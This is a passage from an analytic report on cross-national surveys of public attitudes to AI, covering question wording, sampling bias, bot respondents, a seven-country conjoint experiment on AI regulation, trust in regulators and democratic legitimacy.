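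Long-range expectations are also similar across differently worded questions. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's impact on the United States over 10 years, 18% expected it to be positive and 42% negative. When Pew asked about its impact on society over 20 years, 16% expected it to be positive and 40% negative, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026).

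Most respondents in two 2026 polls expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but the share expecting an increase was more than three times as large in one poll as in the other. In May, CBS News (2026) asked whether AI would increase or decrease the number of jobs, without a time limit, and 65% said decrease and 18% increase. In a Pew Research Center survey a month later, the figures were 71% and 5%. Pew offered "not sure", which 14% chose, but this would explain the difference in expected increases only if nearly all of them would otherwise have expected more jobs.

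The order of countries is less dependable. The table compares four results from 2025, three from Ipsos and one from Pew Research Center's 25-country survey:

| Country | Nervous (Ipsos) | Excited (Ipsos) | More benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos) | Mainly concerned (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 67% | 40% | 47% | 49% |
| United States | 64% | 38% | 42% | 50% |
| India | 65% | 65% | 67% | 19% |
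| Italy | 44% | 49% | 53% | 50% |
| South Korea | 40% | 69% | 67% | 16% |

Australia and the United States are among the most worried countries in both the Ipsos and Pew surveys, and South Korea is among the least. India has the second-highest share of nervous people in the Ipsos survey but one of the lowest shares of mainly concerned people in Pew's. Subtracting excitement from nervousness removes much of that contradiction, leaving India at zero, Australia at +27 and South Korea at −29.

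Subtraction doesn't help with Italy, which comes out at −5 although Pew found Italians as concerned as Americans. A wording experiment in Italy could show how much of this mismatch comes from the questions, but the randomised tests described here all used American respondents, mostly in 2018 or 2023.

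## Whether answers from different countries can be compared

Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025) found that 49% of Kenyan adults said they had heard nothing at all about AI. When interviewers then asked how its growing use in daily life made them feel, only 10% of Kenyan adults gave no answer. At least 39% therefore described their feelings about AI after saying they had heard nothing about it. In the United States, at most 5% did so, because only 5% had heard nothing.

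Who is missing from a sample, how people use answer scales and what they feel safe telling a stranger also make it harder to compare countries. Most of these problems tend to push the figures in one direction, and pollsters can correct some of them.

### People who have never heard of AI

The last column of the table shows the smallest possible share of adults who answered without having heard of AI. This is the share if everyone who gave no answer had never heard of AI, so the true share is probably higher.

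| Country | Had heard nothing about AI | Gave no answer about feelings | Answered without having heard of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 49% | 10% | At least 39% |
| Indonesia | 43% | 5% | At least 38% |
| Brazil | 30% | 5% | At least 25% |
| South Africa | 34% | 10% | At least 24% |
| South Korea | 21% | 1% | At least 20% |
| India | 35% | 26% | At least 9% |
| United States | 5% | 1% | At least 4% |

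Some respondents knew about AI only from the survey's awareness question, which describes it in one sentence as technology that learns to do human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures. They may well have picked the safe middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 43% of Kenyans chose. That would make both concern and excitement look rarer than they are among people who know about AI. But in 2021, when people in East Africa probably knew even less about AI, many of them expected harm from it, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

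Gallup asks people how they feel about AI only if they have heard of it. Gault reports that a median of 81% had heard of it across Gallup's first 37 countries, so the results leave out about a fifth of adults in a typical country. In Kenya, 87% of those asked had positive feelings about AI. If awareness there were still at the 48% that Pew Research Center found in 2025, they would make up about 42% of all adults. The real figure is probably higher, because awareness has probably risen since and Gallup's question may remind people of tools they know by another name.

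Pollsters could easily fix this by publishing every result twice, once for all adults and once for those who have heard of AI. Pew has the data to do this because the same people answered both questions.

### What people think the question is about

Gallup's test interviews were cognitive interviews, in which the interviewer puts a draft question to someone, then asks what they took it to mean, what came to mind and how they settled on an answer. According to Lau and Nugroho, local interviewers did this in November and December 2025 with an average of 12 people in each of the four countries, including people who used AI and people who didn't. Besides replacing its abstract definition and its choice between hope and worry, Gallup split "daily", its top category of AI use, into finer ones to identify the heaviest users.

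One South African participant called ChatGPT the fifteenth employee of his company, was uneasy about job losses in South Africa, and feared that AI was "gonna kill us". A question that made him choose between hopeful and worried would have recorded only part of his view. Other participants felt differently about AI's present and its future, including an Indian participant who found AI dangerous for now but thought it might improve.

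Gallup's new definition names different tools in each country, so it is familiar everywhere, but people in two countries may be judging different products. Twelve interviews per country can reveal a confusing question but can't show that its replacement works equally well in 140 countries. Gallup plans to check during the main survey whether the definition produces comparable answers.

Another remedy is to replace the general question with specific ones. An expert group at the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, advises countries that measure AI use to ask about particular activities or areas of life rather than AI in general. The ISSP takes a similar approach to attitudes, with separate questions on jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery. Bautista and colleagues found that Americans were more worried than average about jobs and less comfortable than average with driverless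 cars, but close to the average on surgery. A ranking of countries on "worry about AI" therefore depends on which uses respondents think of.

Even when a survey question is specific, people in different countries can bring very different knowledge to it. For example, Americans in several cities can hail a driverless taxi, while most Filipinos have probably never seen a driverless car.

### Who is missing from the sample

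In the method notes to its multi-country polls, Ipsos treats its online panel samples in countries such as the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea as representative of adults under 75. It warns that its samples in other countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Thailand and Turkey, are more urban, better educated or wealthier than the population, and advises readers to read those results as the views of the more connected part of society.

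Greece shows how large the resulting error can be. In Pew's 2025 survey, which reached Greeks by telephone, 47% were mainly concerned about AI. The figure was 20% among those who were online almost constantly and 52% among everyone else, according to Pew Research Center. These numbers fit together only if about 16% of Greek adults are online almost constantly. Suppose an online panel drew half its members from that group. It would find

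0.50 × 20% + 0.50 × 52% = 36%,

which is 11 points too low. Greece would drop from fifth to tenth among Pew's 25 countries without a single Greek changing their mind. Quotas for age would recover some of the 11 points, because young people are online more, but not the part that comes from differences between people of the same age.

The size of the error depends on how much the panel's mix of people differs from the country's and on how much the groups disagree. Both vary between countries, which distorts a ranking.

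Mexico may be an example of survey methods affecting the results. In an online poll that Ipsos (2026) ran for Google in autumn 2025, 69% of Mexicans were excited about AI, according to Google. A few months earlier, a face-to-face Pew survey found that 13% of Mexicans were mainly excited and 47% were equally concerned and excited. Even if everyone in the middle group had chosen excitement, the total would have been only 60%, so the lack of a middle option in the Ipsos poll can't explain the whole gap. The online sample and the wording are likely causes of the rest.

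Telephone and face-to-face interviews reach more of the population than web surveys, but few programmes can afford to use the same method everywhere. The United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* used the telephone in 19 countries and the web in Germany and the United States, so Indians spoke to a live interviewer while Americans answered privately on a screen. Survey researchers often find that people give more positive answers to a live interviewer, so part of the gap between Americans and Indians may come from the method.

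The same problem could affect Pew's ranking, because Americans and Australians, who rank first and third for concern, answered as members of standing panels, and the Americans did so mostly online. But concern is just as high in Italy and Greece, where Pew interviewed people by telephone, so the survey method can't explain the whole pattern. To measure its effect, a pollster could randomly assign people in one country to answer on a screen or to an interviewer and compare the results.

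### How people use answer scales

People in some countries pick the ends of a scale more readily than people in others. Pew Research Center asked respondents how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country to regulate AI, with answers from "a lot of trust" to "no trust at all". Respondents in India chose one of those two answers in 57% of their ratings, compared with 49% in Nigeria, 37% in Germany and 24% in both Japan and South Korea.

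Some of this reflects real opinion, since 71% of Indians have a lot of trust in their own country on AI. But excluding that question, the Indian share is still 49%, compared with 27% in Japan. The habit matters most when a pollster reports only the strongest answer. For trust in the United States, 24% of Indians and 13% of South Koreans chose "a lot", which makes Indians look almost twice as trusting. Adding those who chose "some trust" narrows the gap to 64% and 58%.

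People's habit of agreeing with statements may inflate both nervousness and excitement in Ipsos's Indian results. It can't affect Pew's question on concern, which contains no statement to agree with, but that question has a different weakness, which is that the share of people choosing the middle answer varies widely between countries. It was 61% in South Korea, 55% in Japan and 53% in Germany, compared with 36% in Nigeria and 35% in Turkey. South Korea's share of mainly concerned people is very low partly because so many Koreans choose the middle answer, whether from mixed feelings or to avoid taking sides.

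Statisticians use the term measurement invariance for the condition that a question measures the same thing, on the same scale, in every country. The usual test treats each answer as the product of a hidden attitude:

answer = *a* + *b* × attitude + chance

Here *a* is the baseline answer, which can be higher where people tend to agree with survey statements, and *b* is how much the answer rises with each point of the attitude. Suppose two countries are equally worried, at 5 on a hidden scale of 0 to 10, and *b* is 0.5 in both. If *a* is 0.5 in the first country and 1.0 in the second, their average answers on a five-point scale will be 3.0 and 3.5, and the second country will wrongly appear more worried.

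Researchers check the condition in stages. First, the same questions must group together in every country, which suggests that they reflect the same attitudes. If each question's *b* is also equal across countries, researchers can compare how the attitude relates to other traits, such as age. They can compare the countries' averages only if each question's *a* is equal too, and data covering many countries often fail at this last stage.

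The test needs several questions about the same attitude, usually at least three. Pew measures concern with a single question, so nobody can run the test on the best-known ranking of countries by public concern.

Psychologists have begun to test longer scales. Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues, in *Assessing the attitude towards artificial intelligence* (2021), put five statements about AI to 461 people in Germany, 413 in China and 84 in the United Kingdom. In all three samples, the answers formed the same two groups, acceptance and fear. That is good evidence for the first stage, but it isn't enough to conclude that Germans fear AI more than the Chinese do. The samples also weren't matched, since three-quarters of the Germans were women, compared with about a third of the Chinese.

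Anchoring vignettes can correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. Respondents rate their own worry and then that of an invented person, who is described the same way in every country. For example, Maria reads about AI every week and sometimes lies awake over her son's job prospects. Suppose people in country A rate both themselves and Maria 3.0 on average, while people in country B rate themselves 3.5 and Maria 4.0. People in B rate their own worry higher than people in A do, but they also rate Maria's higher, and relative to her they are less worried than people in A.

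The political scientist Gary King and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico to rate how much say they had in government, and also to rate how much say invented people had. The Chinese rated their own say higher than Mexicans did, although Mexicans could vote their government out. After the researchers corrected for how each group rated the invented people, the order reversed.

The method assumes that people in every country understand Maria's situation in the same way and judge her by the standard they apply to themselves. It also makes interviews longer, since respondents usually rate several invented people. The polling programmes described so far report percentages without such a correction.

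### Careless, bogus and automated respondents

Some people click through online surveys without reading them, and others lie about themselves to qualify for payment. In 2022 Pew researchers asked members of opt-in panels whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes.

Such answers do the most harm to estimates of rare beliefs. Suppose 2% of a population hold a belief and 6% of the sample answer yes or no at random. The survey will find

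0.94 × 2% + 0.06 × 50% ≈ 5%,

more than double the truth. A belief held by half the population would still come out at 50%. Careless answers could therefore greatly exaggerate how many people expect AI to end humanity within ten years, for example, while hardly affecting the share who expect AI to cut jobs. They can also create false differences between countries if some panels contain many more careless people than others. Few pollsters publish enough to check.

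Probability panels have less of this problem, because people can't sign themselves up to earn money. In March 2025, Pew Research Center checked its American panel for people who skipped most questions or always picked the first or last answer, and removed three out of 3,608. Opt-in surveys rely more on attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer. The seven-country experiment on AI policy in the next section used an attention check.

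Language models have weakened that defence. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an automated respondent that kept to an invented person's age, income and politics throughout a survey. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), he reports that it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. He also calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to change the predicted winner in each of seven leading national polls before the 2024 US presidential election.

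The race was nearly tied, so very few responses could tip it. Changing the result of a poll on AI would take more. In a survey of 1,000 people, 48% of whom are worried, replacing 50 respondents with bots that all report worry would raise the figure by about 3 points. That is less than the margin of error for one country, but it could easily change a country's rank or be mistaken for a trend from one year to the next.

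Most people who use a chatbot to answer surveys probably want the payment and don't care about the result. Their answers can still distort a poll about AI, because the people most likely to do this are heavy chatbot users, whose own views of the technology are then missing from the sample. Pollsters can reduce the risk by recruiting from lists of home addresses or interviewing people face to face, though both cost much more than an opt-in panel.

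### Who pays for the survey

Pew and Gallup published results from 37 countries within five days of each other in September 2026. Lippert and colleagues at Pew put job losses in their headline, while Diego-Rosell at Gallup put widespread optimism in his. Gallup asked about each feeling in a separate question, which could account for most of the difference. The contrast is therefore weak evidence of sponsor influence, even though Microsoft is Gallup's partner and Pew's main funder is a charity.

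Google's poll found that 33% of Americans are more excited about AI's possibilities than concerned about its risks, while Pew found 10% mainly excited in 2025. These results are nearly consistent if Google's poll offered no middle option. In Pew's survey, 38% were equally excited and concerned, and if half of them had chosen excitement, Pew would have found 29%.

A sponsor's influence is easier to see in the choice of topics. Google's poll asked how confident people were in technology companies to oversee AI, and Google presents the resulting 74% as part of a mandate for companies and governments to work together. Pew's international survey asked about trust in governments and the European Union, so its results are not directly comparable with Google's. The trust question in Gallup's project with Microsoft covers only whether AI gives accurate information. Diego-Rosell told Gault that trust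 could also involve safety, fairness, privacy and whether AI acts in people's interests.

Readers who see that daily users trust AI might conclude that those users approve of how companies run it. The best protection against such misreadings is to publish the questionnaire and the data. The ISSP makes its data available to researchers, who can then check what respondents were asked and analyse the answers themselves.

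### Whether people feel free to answer

In an authoritarian country, people may tell an interviewer what they think the government wants to hear. This problem matters most for China because it is a leading developer of AI and its public seems relaxed about the technology. The Chinese government also promotes AI as a national goal, so a complaint about AI can sound like a complaint about government policy.

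Pew's 2025 survey covered 25 countries but not China. UNDP interviewed 1,008 people there by telephone, and Gallup and some academic surveys have also covered it. People surveyed by phone can't be sure who is listening or whether their answers could be traced to their number.

Political scientists use list experiments to find out how much people hide their views. The researcher gives half the sample a list of harmless statements and asks how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as one supporting the ruling party. If the first half agree with 2.1 statements on average and the second half with 2.8, about 70% support the party, and nobody has had to say individually that they do.

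Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents said they supported the Chinese Communist Party. In the list experiments, support was between 50% and 70%.

A gap of 20 to 40 points on support for the party doesn't mean a similar gap on AI. The gaps are probably most similar on trust in the government to regulate AI, which is in effect a question about the government. Worry about chatbots or driverless cars is less political. Two other findings also suggest that fear of the government isn't the main reason for the relaxed answers from China. People in Japan and South Korea, both democracies, also report little worry about AI. And in Egypt, which has an authoritarian government, Gallup found that people who had heard of AI reported more negative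 feelings than positive ones.

A list experiment on AI itself would give a firmer answer, but it needs a large sample. If the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 1, a survey of 1,000 people would estimate the hidden share with a margin of error of about 12 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 6,000 people.

### From the safest comparison to the weakest

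The safest comparison is between two years in the same country, when the pollster has kept the question and method the same. Habits such as choosing the middle answer change slowly, so their effects mostly cancel out. The rise in the share of Americans who told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, is therefore better evidence of a real difference in opinion than any seven-point gap between two countries. The main problem with comparing years is that people's understanding of AI can change. ChatGPT hadn't been released when Americans answered in 2021, so part of the jump in concern in 2023 may have occurred because people were in effect answering a different question.

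When a survey finds a large gap between groups within one country, the direction of the gap is usually reliable. Young and old Greeks hear the same questions from the same interviewers, but they may not use the answer options in the same way, and older Greeks were less likely than younger ones to answer at all. It is much less certain whether the age gap is larger in Greece than in Brazil, because that comparison has all the problems of comparing countries.

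Comparisons between broad groups of countries are less reliable but still useful. Pollsters using different questions, samples and interview methods have found that people in English-speaking countries worry more than South Koreans do. The evidence that people in richer countries worry more than people in poorer ones is weaker than the number of polls suggests, because online panels and Gallup's awareness filter both make poorer countries look more hopeful than they are. Pew's 2025 survey avoided both problems except in the few countries where it used panels, so it provides the most credible evidence that concern is higher in richer countries.

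Exact ranks are the weakest evidence. In Pew's 2025 survey, 35% of the French were mainly concerned. With about 1,000 interviews per country, sampling error alone makes France indistinguishable from ten of the other 24 countries, from the United Kingdom at 39% to Sweden at 31%. The order also depends on how the pollster treats people who gave no answer or chose the middle. Recalculating the results from Pew Research Center in two other reasonable ways gives these shares of mainly concerned people:

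| Country | Of all adults | Of those who gave an answer | Of those who chose concern or excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 51% | 83% |
| Italy | 50% | 51% | 81% |
| Brazil | 48% | 51% | 83% |
| Canada | 45% | 45% | 83% |
| Spain | 39% | 40% | 67% |
| Germany | 29% | 29% | 63% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 30% | 55% |
| Israel | 21% | 25% | 42% |
| India | 19% | 26% | 54% |
| South Korea | 16% | 16% | 42% |

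Canada ranks sixth of the 25 countries on the first measure of concern but ties with the United States for first on the third. Spain falls from joint seventh to fourteenth, and Germany ranks below Nigeria on the second measure but above it on the third. However, the same six countries rank highest on all three measures (the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil, Greece and Canada), and the same three rank lowest (South Korea, Israel and India).

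## What people want governments to do, and whom they trust to do it

Most people in most countries agree that AI needs rules, but they may disagree about what the rules should aim at, who should write them, and whether each country should have its own. Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment on those three choices. In December 2025 the survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults from its online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

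### How a conjoint experiment works

Participants saw two invented proposals for regulating AI side by side, chose the one they preferred, and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). A computer randomly picked one of two versions of each feature:

| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
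| Rule-maker | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | National | International |

Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, for a total of 128,151 choices. The computer picked each proposal's features independently, so proposals that aimed at safety were as likely as the others to come from governments or to apply internationally. If people chose the safety proposals more often, it must be because of that aim.

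The usual measure is the marginal mean, the share of proposals with a given feature that people chose, averaged over the other features. Because people chose one proposal from each pair, a marginal mean of 50% means the feature made no difference. It was about 56% for safety and 44% for innovation, a gap of 12 points. It was 3 points higher for governments than for technology firms, and 3 points higher for international rules than for national ones.

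These gaps understate the preferences, because in many pairs both proposals had the same aim. Three features with two versions each make eight possible proposals. The researchers never paired a proposal with an identical one, which left seven possible rivals, three of them with the same aim. In 3/7 of pairs, or about 43%, people therefore couldn't express a preference about the aim, and proposals with either aim won half the time. If *s* is the share who chose safety in the other 57%, then

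0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × *s* ≈ 56%,

which gives *s* ≈ 61%. The same calculation gives about 53% for governments over firms and 53% for international over national rules. So people clearly preferred safety, but they were close to evenly split on the other two questions.

The 61% is a share of choices, not of people, so safety could win most choices even if most people preferred innovation. For example, 40% of people might always choose the safety proposal, while the other 60% mildly prefer innovation but care more about who makes the rules. The second group would decide by aim only when both proposals had the same rule-maker, which happens in half of the pairs with different aims. In the other half, they would choose safety half the time. They would therefore choose safety in 25% of these pairs, and the overall share would be 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 25% = 55%. There is no sign that this happened, but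 the researchers could check by looking at the pairs that differed only in aim, which should be about one in seven, or some 18,000.

### What people chose in each country

Each figure in the table is the share of choices among pairs that differed on that feature, converted in the same way from Lundgren and Tallberg's results for each country. "Unclear" marks results that could be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national rules |
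|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 69% | 55% | 53% |
| Germany | 68% | 55% | 54% |
| United States | 65% | 52% | 50% (unclear) |
| South Africa | 62% | 47% (unclear) | 56% |
| Brazil | 58% | 48% | 54% |
| India | 53% (unclear) | 51% (unclear) | 55% |
| China | 51% (unclear) | 59% | 46% |
| All seven | 61% | 53% | 53% |

Only Britons, Germans and Americans preferred both safety and government rules, though Americans didn't share the preference for international rules. The Chinese clearly preferred national rules. Brazilians slightly preferred letting technology firms regulate themselves.

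Lundgren and Tallberg say that people in all seven countries prefer safety, though the result for China is uncertain. India's result also narrowly misses statistical significance, as their supplement acknowledges. Both results become significant without the survey weights. Only 5% of the Indian sample had the lowest level of schooling, so some of those respondents are weighted as heavily as 17 average ones, which makes the Indian estimates very imprecise. The main issue for China is the size of the preference, since a 51% to 49% split would hardly matter even if it were real.

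The researchers suggest that people in China and India put more weight on growth, and that Brazilians and South Africans doubt their governments' capacity to regulate a complex technology. They also suggest that people in the two leading AI powers want to keep control of it at home. These explanations are plausible, but seven countries are too few to test them. Some Chinese respondents may also have hesitated to choose technology firms over their government.

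A country's level of concern is a poor guide to how strongly its people prefer safety. Brazilians were far more likely than Germans to be mainly concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey, yet Germans chose safety much more often. Among individuals, however, those who saw AI as a risk, thought its consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly preferred safety more strongly than others did.

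### How firm the preferences are

The preference for safety hardly varied across uses of AI. People chose safety in 61% of the relevant pairs about the workplace, 60% about policing and 62% about warfare. The other two preferences varied more. People had no clear preference between governments and firms as rule-makers for the workplace, where firms are the main users of AI, but they chose governments 54% of the time for policing and 53% for warfare. Support for international rules was highest for warfare, at 54%.

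The order of the topics also affected the results on who should make the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg shuffled the three topics and found that the lead for governments was 4 points larger in the topic people saw second, and 3 points larger in the third, than in the first. The average lead was only about 3 points, so it must have been about half a point in the first topic. People may have needed practice before they paid attention to the rule-maker, or the repetition may have given them an opinion they didn't have at the start. Either way, I would not put much weight on the preference for governments outside China, Germany and the United Kingdom. The order did not significantly change the preference for safety.

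In 56% of pairs, people chose the proposal that came first. This suggests that many people answered quickly, but it doesn't bias the estimates, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions.

The attention check was a question that seemed to be about news sources but told people to select only radio and TikTok. About 61% did so, ranging from 47% in India to 72% in South Africa. Dropping everyone who failed barely changed the results and made the preferences slightly stronger. If the 39% who failed had all chosen proposals at random, the others would have had to choose safety about 68% of the time to produce the overall figure of 61% for safety, and dropping those who failed would have raised that figure by 7 points. Most of those who failed must therefore have paid some attention to the proposals. They may have missed the instruction because it was near the end of a long paragraph,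 which many people skim.

### Who supports regulating AI at all

Before showing any proposals, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people whether they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.3, between "somewhat agree" and "agree". China had the highest average (5.6), followed by the United Kingdom (5.5), the United States (5.4), Germany and Brazil (5.3 each), South Africa (5.1) and India (4.8). Answers in India were about twice as spread out as in China, so the Indian average combines many strong supporters with a sizeable group who disagreed. People's tendency to agree with survey statements (acquiescence bias) may have raised all these averages.

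A regression showed which people were more supportive than others in the same country:

| Group | Compared with | Difference on the 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of education | Lowest level | +0.66 |
| See AI as a risk | See AI as an opportunity | +0.63 |
| High income | Low income | +0.62 |
| Aged 65 and over | Aged 18–34 | +0.60 |
| Answered three factual questions on AI correctly | Got at least one wrong | +0.26 |
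| See AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity | See AI as an opportunity | −0.21 |

Gender, occupation, political ideology and trust in the government made no clear difference. The whole model explained 15% of the variation in support.

Support for regulation therefore reflects more than worry. Less educated people are often more concerned about AI, but in this experiment better educated people were more likely to want it regulated. People who saw AI as an opportunity also supported regulation more than people who saw it as neither good nor bad. One reason may be that support depends partly on having thought about the subject. Some people with no opinion probably chose the middle of both scales.

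Better-off people also wanted a different kind of regulation. The researchers compared 1,632 people who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these. In the better-off group, the lead for safety was about 8 points smaller and the lead for governments over firms was about 9 points larger. The researchers hadn't registered this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, the people most likely to write AI rules care less than the rest of the public about putting safety first.

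More surprisingly, occupation doesn't predict whether people want AI regulated, even though many people expect AI to eliminate jobs. Lundgren and Tallberg take this to mean that people in all kinds of work worry about jobs. It could equally mean that worry about jobs has little to do with support for regulation, and their data on occupation can't distinguish the two explanations.

### A safety option without a price

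The biggest weakness of the experiment is that the safety option had no stated drawback. Real safety rules can delay useful products, raise their prices or help foreign competitors, and a government has to weigh those drawbacks. The wording may also have favored safety. "People's safety against AI harms" implies that there are harms and identifies who would be protected, while "technological innovation in AI" names no benefit and nobody who would receive it. Some people who chose safety may have been choosing people over technology.

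The researchers anticipated part of this problem. Before each topic, participants read a short introduction that described benefits as well as risks. The one on the workplace, for example, mentioned both greater productivity and lost jobs. But participants saw only the short labels when they compared proposals.

Other evidence on trade-offs is mixed. Magistro and colleagues found that people cared about prices as well as jobs, but most voters in the Change Research poll accepted the risk of falling behind China. Neither study shows how a trade-off would change the results in Brazil or India.

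Participants also never had the option of no regulation. Even the least popular combination (innovation, technology firms and national rules) had an average rating of about 4.5, above the neutral 4, which Lundgren and Tallberg take as a sign of broad support for regulating AI. The most popular combination (safety, governments and international rules) averaged about 4.8, still short of "somewhat support". I read these ratings as lukewarm approval of all the combinations. The difference is clearer in the forced choices, where the model predicts that the most popular combination would win 59% of its pairs and the least popular 41%.

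According to the researchers, the most popular combination of features is close to the European Union's AI Act, and the least popular resembles the current American approach. The comparison is loose, because the experiment varied three features and a real law contains hundreds of provisions. The next section discusses whether governments should follow such preferences.

### Rules for advanced AI

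The experiment provides little direct evidence about rules for advanced AI. The survey defined AI with examples such as self-driving cars, medical data analysis and factory automation. The introductions to the three topics described call centres, facial recognition and attack drones. The warfare introduction came closest to loss of control, since it mentioned missile systems that operate with little or no human oversight. Respondents did not evaluate tests of powerful models before release or limits on training new ones.

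A general preference for safety may not carry over to such measures. The gap between attitudes to AI and to high-level machine intelligence in the 2018 American survey suggests that people could also support much stricter rules for advanced AI than for today's uses. The researchers also did not test support for a pause in development or a ban on building superhuman AI. The 2023 polls on a six-month pause covered only Americans, who are unusually worried about AI.

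A conjoint experiment could measure how people weigh these policies against their drawbacks. Proposals might vary in whether developers must pass an independent test, whether there is a limit on training, whether China accepts the same rules, and how many years the rules would delay new medicines. Suppose that requiring a test raised the share of people choosing a proposal by 10 points, and each year of delay lowered it by 4. A test would then be worth about two and a half years of delay to the average respondent. That figure would be much more useful to a legislator than knowing that 61% of people prefer safety over innovation. Running the same experiment in several countries would show whether people in poorer ones object more to delay.

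### Trust in one's own country to regulate AI

In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively and 32% did not (Poushter, Corichi and Fagan, 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). Trust was highest in India (89%), Indonesia (74%) and Israel (72%), and lowest in Greece (22%). Americans were almost evenly divided, with 44% trusting their country and 47% not.

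More Americans expressed trust than the 31% in the Ipsos survey, perhaps because this question was about the respondent's country, while Ipsos asked about the government. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), a later account of Pew's American surveys, reports that 67% distrust government regulation of AI and 59% distrust companies to manage it. Some Americans may trust their courts, states or universities more than they trust the administration in Washington.

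People who doubt their government can still want it to act. According to Stanford HAI, 41% of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, while 27% thought it would go too far. The first worry was more common in all 50 states. The conjoint experiment found that Americans slightly preferred government rules to self-regulation. Distrust of companies probably explains part of this preference, but it can't explain all of it, because even people with high trust in technology companies leaned slightly towards governments. Many people may object to a company writing its own rules even if it behaves well.

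In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, trust in government didn't predict whether people wanted AI regulated, but people with more of it had a stronger preference for governments as the rule-makers. In most of the seven countries, people had more confidence in technology companies than in their government, most of all in India and South Africa. That fits the lack of a clear preference for government rules in those two countries. The Indian result fits less well with Pew's finding that 89% of Indians trust their country on AI. Some of the mismatch may arise because Pew interviewed people face to face, while Lundgren and Tallberg used an online panel.

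### Trust in the European Union, the United States and China

Pew also asked how much people trusted the EU, the U.S. and China to regulate AI effectively. The table shows the 2025 medians, from Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), alongside the 2026 medians for seven middle-income countries, from The News International.

| Regulator | Trust, 25 countries, 2025 | Do not trust, 25 countries, 2025 | Trust, 7 middle-income countries, 2026 |
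|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 43% |

The 2025 and 2026 figures in the last column can't show whether China overtook the EU and the United States, because the two surveys covered different countries. Nine of the 25 countries in 2025 were EU members, and all seven in 2026 were middle-income. China was already ahead of the United States in some middle-income countries in 2025, including Indonesia and South Africa.

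In Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and the Palestinian territories, people now trust China to regulate AI more than they trust the US or the EU. According to *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, CGTN, this comparison covers 12 countries and regions, about a third of the 37 that Pew surveyed that year, so it does not represent world opinion. Even in the seven middle-income countries, typically fewer than half of people trusted China.

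The EU's lead in 2025 also reflected trust outside the union. A median of 54% trusted it in the nine member states surveyed, and 48% did in the other countries. Among the member states, trust was highest in Germany and the Netherlands and lowest in France, Greece, Italy and Poland. Europeans who support right-wing populist parties trusted the EU less than other Europeans did, and trusted the United States more. In 19 countries, younger adults were more likely than older ones to trust China as a regulator, and in 19 countries better-educated people were more likely to trust the EU.

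These answers probably reflect people's opinions of the three powers more than their knowledge of AI rules. Pew Research Center found that people with a favourable view of a power were generally more likely to trust it on AI. Few respondents in Sri Lanka or Mexico can have compared the EU's AI Act with Chinese regulation. Opinions of the powers can shift quickly. Miner reports in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) that views of China have recently improved and views of the United States have worsened. Moira Fagan, who worked on Pew's AI report, has linked China's standing as an AI regulator to its better image in many middle-income countries, according to The News International.

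This makes the modest preference for international rules harder to interpret. In the conjoint experiment, "international" meant rules agreed by many countries, and the proposals didn't say who would lead the negotiations or enforce the rules. A South African who trusts China and a German who trusts the EU could both choose international rules while imagining different regulators. Naming an enforcer in the proposals, such as the United Nations, the EU or a joint US-China body, would show how much support remains when people know who would be in charge.

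## What the surveys can and cannot say about democratic legitimacy

Campaigners often argue that because most people want AI regulated, a government that does not regulate it is acting without their consent. Lundgren and Tallberg make the milder claim that rules in line with public preferences are more likely to win compliance, keep people's trust and achieve their aims. If so, regulators have a good reason to read polls, but a popular policy can still lack democratic legitimacy, the rightfulness that comes from a policy's relation to the people it governs.

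### Wishes, process and results

*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) describes three sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from representatives acting on citizens' wishes, which citizens express mainly through elections. Output legitimacy comes from policies that solve people's problems. Schmidt takes these two ideas from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf and adds throughput legitimacy, which comes from a fair process for turning wishes into policies. Such a process requires officials to answer for their decisions, publish information and listen to organised groups of citizens. An AI law that lobbyists drafted in secret could match the polls exactly and still lack throughput legitimacy.

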